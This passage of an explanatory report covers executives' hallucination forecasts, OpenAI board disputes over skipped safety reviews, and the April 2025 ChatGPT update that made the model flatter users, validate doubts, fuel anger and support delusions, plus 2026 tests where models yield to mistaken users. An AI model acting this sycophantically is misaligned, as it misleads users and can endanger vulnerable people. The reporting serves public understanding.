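| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two thirds, but it also lowered its accuracy, the figure companies usually advertise, by seven points. Kalai and colleagues did not tune the models or equalise their costs, so the table is a poor guide to which company's product is best.

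AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. For models from the first half of 2026, the blog Live in the Future reports hallucination rates on this test of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates are far higher than those from SimpleQA mainly because they cover only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. The rate is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 86% of the other 43%, or about 37% of the whole test.

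Neither test measures how often a chatbot misleads someone in ordinary use. Many people ask easier questions than those in the tests, and a product with web search can look up facts the model lacks. But an assistant that summarises a contract can invent a clause, which a quiz about vice presidents would not detect. Bender predicted in 2023 that as models improved, the remaining errors would be in obscure places where readers are less likely to notice them. The tests can't check this prediction, because their graders already have the right answers.

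### How the forecasts turned out

Suleyman's forecast failed on any ordinary reading. "By 2025" could mean the start or the end of that year, but models released in its second half still got between 28% and 47% of SimpleQA questions wrong. On the 20% definition that Marcus reported, Suleyman might have won a bet that didn't specify the test and the product. All four models are above 20% in their default form, but with the two-answer safeguard three of them are below 20% and Claude Opus 4.5 is at 20%.

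Hallucination had probably improved by mid-2025, as Altman forecast. Kalai and colleagues write that rates have fallen substantially since the early models, although "much, much better" has no agreed meaning. His prediction that people would no longer be talking about hallucination was wrong, and he was still discussing it himself about two years after the Delhi talk. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Warns Users Against Blind Trust in AI* (Chawla, 2025) quotes him on the first episode of OpenAI's podcast: "AI hallucinates. It should be the tech that you don't trust that much."

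Huang's November 2024 forecast had not yet failed by October 2026, because "several years" had not clearly passed. His CNBC remark was false when he made it and contradicted his own estimate from just over a year earlier. The Decoder acknowledges that he may have meant hallucination had become much rarer, which would have been defensible.

Amodei's comparison with humans is difficult to judge. A fair test would give people and models the same questions and the same freedom to decline. Most people, asked about an obscure vice president, would presumably say they didn't know, so they might easily give fewer false answers than a model that answers nearly everything. If the test required an answer to every question, the model would probably make fewer errors. His opening caution about measurement was correct, but it also made the claim very hard to refute.

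### Making a forecast gradable

A forecast needs a measure, a date and a probability to be graded, and none of these statements had all three. Altman could have said, for example, that there was a 90% chance that by 30 June 2025 ChatGPT would get fewer than 5% of SimpleQA-style questions wrong while answering at least half of them. Without the requirement to answer at least half, OpenAI could have met the target with a chatbot that refused every question.

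The Brier score is a common way to grade such forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who gives it a 50% chance scores 0.25 either way.

One bad score proves little, because even a perfectly calibrated person who gives each of ten events a 90% chance should expect one of them not to happen. A board would need to collect many forecasts before judging a chief executive by them. The practice might still be worthwhile, because it could reveal an executive who is regularly too optimistic about how soon the engineers will fix a problem.

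Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, ran a market called *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, which cited O'Brien's article. At one point it showed an 8% chance. If the answer was no, as the tests suggest, that forecast has a squared error of 0.0064. But traders had to guess what would count as fixed, because the market's creator had promised only to decide whether the problem "has been fixed or still exists". In a follow-up market, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, he clarified that he would judge the whole product, including web search. That makes the question clearer, but it still sets no acceptable error rate.

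### Leaders who called a problem unsolved

Some leaders have said that they lack a solution. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that AI developers do not understand how their own creations work, and that outsiders are right to be alarmed by this. Interpretability is research into what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. The deadline has not yet passed, and the problem remains unsolved.

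In October 2025 OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. That week Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, wrote publicly that prompt injection remained an unsolved security problem and that attackers would put serious effort into exploiting it. In December OpenAI said the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Early in 2026 The Decoder still listed unresolved security issues among the reasons companies were slow to adopt AI.

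These admissions are better evidence of understanding than the hallucination forecasts, because each man named a specific weakness in products that his own company sells. But the companies could also benefit from the admissions. Anthropic promotes its interpretability research as a reason to trust the company, and a warning about prompt injection may help OpenAI if a customer later complains. OpenAI also released the browser despite the weakness, which shows that a leader can know a failure mode is unsolved and still accept the risk to the business.

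### Salesmanship or ignorance

The hallucination forecasts may have been wrong because the executives misunderstood the problem, or because optimism helped them sell their products. There is good evidence that Altman was not simply ignorant of the problem. O'Brien reports that at the same event in Delhi, Altman told the audience that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". Later in 2023, at a conference run by the software company Salesforce, he explained that developers could make models stay silent unless they were certain, but that such a model "won't have the magic that people like so much", according to ITPro's *OpenAI's Sam Altman*. Two years before the OpenAI paper, he had described the choice between guessing and abstaining much as the paper does, and had given a commercial reason for preferring some guessing.

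That doesn't show he disbelieved his forecast. He may have understood the trade-off and sincerely expected his engineers to overcome it within two years. Models were improving quickly in 2023, and Habib, a trained researcher, was just as hopeful, though he also had a company to promote. Other executives were more careful at the time. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told O'Brien that models predict the next word and "there will be some rate at which the model does that inaccurately". She also had a chatbot to sell, so commercial pressure alone doesn't force executives to promise that hallucination will be solved.

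Suleyman's forecast is more likely to have been salesmanship, if he did tell Marcus that a 20% error rate would count as success. He would then have known that his private standard was much lower than he implied in public. Huang's two statements are inconsistent, but both suited Nvidia. In 2024 the unsolved problem was a reason to buy more computing power, and in 2026 the supposed solution supported his argument that more computing power brings customers more revenue. He may have believed each statement when he made it.

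Internal documents could distinguish between these explanations. If a company was planning for hallucination to remain common in 2025 while its chief executive publicly predicted its end, he was probably overselling. If the company's plan used the same optimistic date, he probably believed it, and it would be more useful to ask whether any of his researchers had told him otherwise.

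## OpenAI's board and the safety reviews it was not told about

A lawsuit can force a company to disclose documents of this kind. In 2024 Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started its competitor xAI, sued the company, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Some of the sworn evidence concerned three releases from 2022 and 2023. In each case, someone responsible for overseeing OpenAI either learned of the release from outside the company, had no chance to review the model beforehand or, according to one witness, received a false account of the rules.

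### Who was supposed to know what

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and restructured in 2019 to raise capital. The nonprofit's board still governed all of OpenAI's activities. Its duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and its independent directors held no shares. In November 2023, the independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University research centre (OpenAI, 2023). Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were also on the board.

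OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, jointly ran the Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. It was separate from OpenAI's own board.

| Person or body | Job | Depended for information on |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit board | Oversee the organisation; appoint and dismiss the chief executive | Altman and his executives |
| Sam Altman, chief executive | Run the company and keep the board informed | His executives and lawyers |
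| Mira Murati, chief technology officer | Lead research, product and safety | Her teams, Altman and the lawyers |
| Deployment Safety Board | Review models before release | Whoever was planning the release |

McCauley joined the board in 2018 believing that its structure could resist pressure from investors. But she testified that the structure worked only if the organisation's leaders kept the board informed, according to a court report in Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. The Deployment Safety Board had a similar weakness, because it could not review a model that nobody submitted.

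The safety board's approval also gave only limited assurance that a model was safe. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who took live notes on the trial for The Verge, Toner said that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety. She described the board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

### The release of ChatGPT

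OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things". She came to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (Daily Journal, 2026) describes her testimony as an example of what she saw as a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight.

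Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, gave an account that agrees with Toner's on the main point. She testified that the "entire board" had expressed extreme concern about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Her testimony alone would carry little weight, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

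The complaint is that directors outside the management heard nothing about the release in advance. "Entire board" can't be literally true, since Altman and Brockman were directors and were running the company. Toner's evidence about the screenshots is stronger than her conclusion about Altman's motives. He may have thought the launch too minor to mention, since OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview and few people foresaw its success. Neither woman's evidence suggests that ChatGPT was unsafe or that OpenAI had failed to test it.

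### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft later made GPT-4 available to users in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, said at the trial that the model itself posed little risk but the precedent mattered, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. A review cannot check staff's judgement of a model's risk if they can skip it whenever they consider the model harmless.

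TechCrunch counts Microsoft's deployment of the model among the red flags that led OpenAI's board to remove Altman, so the directors must have learned of it by November 2023. That does not establish when they found out, who told them, or whether Altman knew in advance.

The joint arrangement may have made such news less likely to reach the board. A Microsoft engineer who noticed the missing review would not normally report to OpenAI's directors. The information would have had to pass from Microsoft to OpenAI and then up through OpenAI's management, and the board had no direct way to know that a review was missing.

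### GPT-4 Turbo

The third episode is a 2023 conversation between two executives, Altman and Murati. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

Murati had checked the claim with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel. She concluded that Kwon and Altman were not saying the same thing, according to *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. Asking Kwon was a simple and effective check, because Altman had attributed the opinion to him.

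Press reports of her evidence do not name the new model. Its name comes from a deposition (sworn questioning before a trial) that Sutskever gave on 1 October 2025. In autumn 2023 he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, one section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", and OpenAI's lawyer called its subject "the Turbo matter".

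The memo relied on Murati, so it does not independently corroborate her account. Sutskever confirmed to that lawyer, Sarah Eddy, that all the screenshots in the section came from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the Deployment Safety Board. At the time he thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed a review, because he fully believed Murati, but he realised in hindsight that he had not known. He told Eddy that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

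Murati's evidence is also consistent with an honest mistake. Altman may have misunderstood Kwon, or Kwon may have given a qualified answer that each of them remembered differently. Murati spoke to both men, so she was in a good position to judge, but the mismatch between their accounts does not alone show that Altman intended to deceive her.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a more serious allegation at the trial, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. Murati's reported answers support only part of this. They concern what Altman told her about the lawyers' opinion, and they don't establish that the model was released without a review.

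### The board removes Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. It announced that it had done so because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. The directors gave no examples. Toner later testified that the process began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns, and that the board acted on a pattern of behaviour rather than any one event.

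Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He sent his memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he expected him to find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear". These precautions may have protected the directors' deliberations, but they also meant that nobody put the memo's claims to Altman, or apparently to Kwon, before the board acted on its concerns.

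Hundreds of employees demanded Altman's return, and on 21 November the company agreed to rehire him. Murati wanted him back too, even though her complaints had filled much of Sutskever's memo. She testified that the board had not followed a trustworthy process and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever came to think the board had rushed the process because the directors were inexperienced in board matters.

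Toner and McCauley left the board. Campbell told the court that she had worried their replacements lacked the same kind of safety experience.

### What WilmerHale found

The new board asked two of its members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, to oversee an outside review of the dismissal. They interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, Taylor said in a December update (OpenAI, 2023). The firm conducted dozens of interviews, examined more than 30,000 documents and finished in March 2024.

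OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not publish the report and released only a summary. In the summary, which OpenAI still has on its website, the main findings are that:

- a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to his removal;
- the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security";
- the directors' public statement accurately gave their reasons;
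- they acted without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond;
- they had the discretion to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

WilmerHale's published findings establish that the board dismissed Altman for the reason it gave, that it thought he lacked candour. The summary contains no finding on whether he had misled anyone and no mention of the three releases.

The finding about product safety is fairly easy to reconcile with TechCrunch's list of red flags, though the two seem to conflict. A director may think that GPT-4 did no harm in India and still lose trust in managers who did not mention the missing review. The complaint would then be about candour, even though the missing information was about safety.

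OpenAI's board could have published more, but its members had a reason to want the matter closed. They had taken over a company that nearly collapsed over it and were about to express full confidence in Altman. Zilis testified that she was especially worried that the firm, in her view, had not told the public what really happened. Alongside the summary, OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors, which would at least give staff another way to report a skipped review. The company has since set up other safety bodies.

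### Evidence and defence at the trial

Musk sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, not over the safety reviews. He wanted the defendants to give up as much as $150 billion to the nonprofit, and he wanted the court to undo the creation of the for-profit company and remove Altman and Brockman. His lawyers used the reviews to argue that commercial aims had displaced the mission and that Altman was not trustworthy.

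The jury saw Murati's recorded testimony on 6 May. She complained that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and that he set executives against each other. She said her criticism was entirely about management. On GPT-4 Turbo, she objected that Altman had undermined her ability to do her job, but she did not claim that the model was dangerous.

Earlier reporting suggests that Murati's worries were once broader. *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) cites the journalist Karen Hao's account that Murati told staff in 2023 she was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). That remark could be about management, safety or both. Her sworn description is the better guide to how she now sees the dispute, though she gave it while running a rival AI company, Thinking Machines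 Lab.

McCauley's recorded evidence followed on 7 May. She described "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. This is direct evidence of how far the directors trusted the information they received, but weaker evidence of what Altman had told them, because the reported passages give few details.

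David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified the same day as an expert on nonprofit governance. Molo asked him to assume that the allegation about GPT-4 Turbo was true. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. He also considered it unacceptable for a chief executive to give a board incomplete or unreliable information.

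Schizer's opinion is useful on what a board should do but adds no evidence about what happened, since an expert in his position takes the facts from the lawyer who hired him. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he estimated his total pay at $300,000 to $375,000. One of Microsoft's lawyers attacked him for knowing nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he did not need to know about it to explain a board's responsibilities. He was surely right on the narrow point that directors need honest reports from the chief executive.

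Altman testified on 12 May. When Molo asked whether he was trustworthy, he said "I believe so." Asked whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not. He also acknowledged having heard that business associates called him a liar. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports these answers, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him as calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Neither article reports an answer about what he told Murati in 2023, and his general answers reveal very little about that conversation.

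OpenAI's lawyers focused their defence on Musk, arguing that he had accepted a for-profit OpenAI when he thought he could control it (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026) and that he now wanted to damage a competitor. Altman testified that restructuring was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. Several of the last witnesses, including OpenAI's "chief futurist", disputed that the company had abandoned its safety commitments. The chief futurist recalled Musk calling him a "jackass" for questioning Musk's commitment to AI safety (Miller, *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*, 2026).

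### The verdict

On 18 May the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The law gave him three years to sue. The jury concluded that he had known about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, DW reports. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

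The defendants won the case, but the court did not decide whether Altman had been honest with the board or with Murati. The jurors did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), and they did not need to decide whether Microsoft had helped in the alleged breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict therefore neither clears Altman over GPT-4 Turbo nor means that a court has accepted Murati's evidence.

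The jury's one finding about what a founder knew concerned Musk. It answered a narrow question about a date, and the jurors had emails and other records to consult.

### How much weight the testimony can bear

Trials are valuable because each side tests the other's witnesses. Molo questioned Sutskever and brought out the accusation that Altman lied about the Deployment Safety Board. Eddy then brought out how little Sutskever knew about it himself. Someone who had read only the memo, or only an article based on it, would probably have overestimated the strength of the evidence.

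Neither Campbell nor Murati made her evidence as damaging to OpenAI as she could have, which is a reason to take the damaging parts seriously. Musk's team called Campbell as a witness, yet she described the risk in India as small. She also conceded to OpenAI's lawyers that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Murati accused Altman of dishonesty but had wanted him to keep his job.

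Many of the witnesses still had something at stake. Altman was a defendant, Murati runs a competitor, and Toner and McCauley had lost their places on the board after trying to remove Altman. This doesn't make their evidence false, but when a claim rests on one person's memory of a private conversation, as Murati's does, a second account from someone with different interests, most obviously Kwon, would help a great deal.

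The testimony also depends on memory. Sutskever answered questions almost two years after the dismissal, and he could not recall exactly what D'Angelo had asked him to prepare or be certain whether he had shown Murati the finished memo. At the trial, Zilis remembered messages that she had not remembered in her deposition. She attributed this to reviewing the documents many times. Eddy remarked that her "long-lost memories have since been recovered". A witness who reviews documents may recover a real memory or may only learn from them what to say.

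Lawyers also select which testimony other people hear. The jury watched only segments of McCauley's recorded deposition, and the public transcript of Sutskever's deposition skips from page 132 to 166 and from page 169 to 300. When Molo asked what Sutskever's stake in OpenAI had been worth at the time of the dismissal, Sutskever's lawyer told his client not to give a figure. The figure might have shown that Sutskever had a financial motive for later changing his mind.

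Press reports can introduce further errors. Reuters reported that Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos", while Bloomberg Government reported that she accused Musk of it. Reuters is probably right, because her other complaints were about Altman, and Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018.

Messages sent at the time avoid some of these problems. Fortune (2026) reports that in the days after his dismissal, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." For GPT-4 Turbo, the equivalent evidence would be any messages between Altman and Kwon about the review, and the Deployment Safety Board's records of which models it examined and when.

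## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users to an absurd degree. Some of the company's testers had noticed before the launch that something was wrong, and the people who approved the update knew of their doubts. The episode is much better documented than the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, which depended on one person's memory of a private conversation. OpenAI published two accounts of the update within eight days, and many employees later spoke to reporters.

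The update changed GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. When one user jokingly proposed opening a café for soggy cereal, the chatbot answered that the plan had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. More dangerously, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the second of the company's two accounts.

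### Changes that looked harmless one at a time

The ratings used in the last stage of a model's training combine several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Engineers choose how much weight each signal gets.

OpenAI's engineers usually test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one update. The April update included changes to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

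OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company did not publish how much weight each signal carried. In a hypothetical example, a man asks about his plan to open a café on an empty street. The main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9.

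| Weight on users' ratings | Score of candid answer | Score of flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If two changes each shift 20% of the weight towards what users like, the candid answer still scores higher when engineers test either change alone, but training starts to reward flattery when both are in place.

### The evidence before the launch

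The engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

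HH also did well on OpenAI's "offline" evaluations, which use prepared questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch.

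OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Some OpenAI researchers were also studying related issues such as emotional reliance, and Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

The remaining check was a trial by expert staff, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

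Both accounts could be accurate if the team identified the problem in its own channel and the decision-makers heard only a complaint about tone. If the decision-makers had read the channel, OpenAI's version would be misleading. OpenAI has not published the messages or a list of who could see them, which together would settle the matter.

### Why the numbers outweighed the testers

OpenAI says it launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and that launching it was "the wrong call". The trial measured whether people liked the model. People often like flattery, so a good result was likely whether the model had become more useful or just more flattering.

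Some invented figures show how little a good result in a user trial should count. Suppose one update in ten is badly sycophantic, and that sycophantic updates do well in the trial 90% of the time and sound ones 80% of the time. A good result then raises the chance that an update is sycophantic only from 10% to 11%. Now suppose expert testers find 60% of sycophantic updates "off", but only 15% of sound ones. If they also find this update "off", the chance rises from 11% to 33%.

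On these figures, the update is still more likely to be sound than not, so the managers who approved it were not necessarily reckless. A product team that delayed updates for every hunch would release very little. But a one-in-three chance of a serious fault in a product with hundreds of millions of users would justify a few more days of testing, particularly when no existing test covered that fault.

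OpenAI had also come to rely on measures of use. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT and had worked at Dropbox and Instacart, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company began tracking how often people used the chatbot in early 2023. Some colleagues asked why that mattered. By April 2025, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, defended the measure by saying that people return to a product they find useful.

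That is often true, but OpenAI already had evidence that heavy use could be a bad sign. In autumn 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't show that use caused the harm, since lonely or unwell people may use a chatbot more, but it does mean that a rising return rate can include people who are doing badly.

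Neither account names the person who made the final decision. OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley was overseeing the update. Altman announced the update on X, writing that OpenAI had "improved both intelligence and personality". There is no public evidence that he knew of the testers' doubts then.

### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained immediately. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

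OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. It attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and told users that they now had a version with "more balanced behavior". Willison (2025), a software developer, had found this account "relatively thin", but likened OpenAI's longer account of 2 May to a good report on a service outage.

The version OpenAI restored was probably less balanced than the company implied. It dated from late March, and the company called it GG. Altman admitted on X that more than one recent update had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They report that OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Altman therefore knew that the problem was older than HH, and the company accepted a milder form of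 it to keep those improvements.

### What users had told executives

Altman had received a different kind of warning in March, when he and other leaders got a surge of emails from people who said they were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. These people said it understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the former general counsel whom Murati had consulted about GPT-4 Turbo, was by then chief strategy officer. He told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails put the new behaviour "on our radar".

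The emails are good evidence that Altman knew of particular cases about a month before the update, but not that he understood the cause. The writers were enthusiastic, so their messages were easy to mistake for praise, and nobody has reported that the lieutenants connected them with the update before its release. OpenAI also had no way to find out how common such conversations were. Its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress.

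Some OpenAI staff had worried about emotional dependence years earlier. In 2020 they examined Replika, an app built on the company's technology, in which many users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, asked the underlying model about eating disorders and suicide and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her account shows what she and her colleagues knew, but not what Turley knew, since he did not join the company until 2022.

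Court documents add little about the April decision. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which names Altman as a defendant, mainly concerns other events. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports that the complaint alleges Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o before its original launch in May 2024. The complaint also reportedly quotes an email in which Jan Leike, who led a safety team, told the board that OpenAI ranked safety third, behind product and revenue. If the quotation is accurate, the directors had a written warning about the company's priorities, though not about flattery. PPC Land reports that the complaint also quotes OpenAI's April 2025 statement on sycophancy.

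Eight more states sued on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that these states have the same lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages, so the complaints are closer to one account than to eight separate ones. No court has yet tested the allegations. A separate investigation by a group of states may uncover more, because its request to OpenAI explicitly covers sycophancy (Ynet, *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*).

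### Estimating how many users are in distress

OpenAI published its first estimates of distress among its users on 27 October 2025, six months after the update. Altman had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. The percentages in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) convert to these numbers of people:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
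|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs and so appear in several rows, which means adding up the rows would overstate the total. OpenAI also warned that small differences in method can change the results considerably when the thing measured is so rare.

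For example, suppose 400,000 of the 800 million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A detection program finds 80% of them, or 320,000, and wrongly flags three in every 10,000 of the other users. Those mistakes add about 240,000 people, for a total of 560,000 flagged. More than 40% of the flags would be false alarms, and the program would have missed 80,000 people who needed help.

The estimates don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Many people have these symptoms without using a chatbot, and someone in a crisis may turn to one because it is available at night. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases are better evidence about ChatGPT's replies, but they can't show how often it does harm.

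The October figures also do not measure the effect of the April update, because by then GPT-5, which was less validating, had replaced GPT-4o as the default model. OpenAI was not searching for psychological distress in the spring, so it has published no earlier figure for comparison. Its leaders could not have looked up the scale of the problem when they approved HH.

### New launch rules and old pressures

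After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only testers' impressions, and even if a user trial looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models.

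These rules address the mistake directly, but OpenAI did not specify who could block a launch or how strong testers' objections would have to be, so a manager under pressure could still decide that "slightly off" was not enough to block one.

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling all employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message, which four employees described to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That target rewards the same qualities that made HH look successful, though it doesn't mean that anyone broke the new rules.

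OpenAI tried to withdraw GPT-4o in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. It retired the model on 13 February 2026, citing declining traffic. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI officials said in internal meetings they struggled to contain the model's potential for harm. If that is right, they understood this failure mode while the company was still selling access to the model.

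### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Newer models have improved in some respects. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London reported in April 2026 that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini tended to support users' delusions, while Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 broke off such conversations and advised the user to seek help. *ChatGPT помог женщине с эпилепсией тайно от врача отказаться от лекарства*, a Russian news report by The Insider, summarises their findings.

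A test of persistence gave worse results. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to play a stubborn, mistaken user who argued with another model for up to 25 exchanges. The simulated user saw each reply before choosing its next tactic. Half of the 200 conversations began with a question that assumed a false fact, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and half with a request for advice that rested on a stereotype. A model "collapsed" if it asserted the false belief as a general truth in its own words.

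| Model | False fact: collapse within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype: collapse within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
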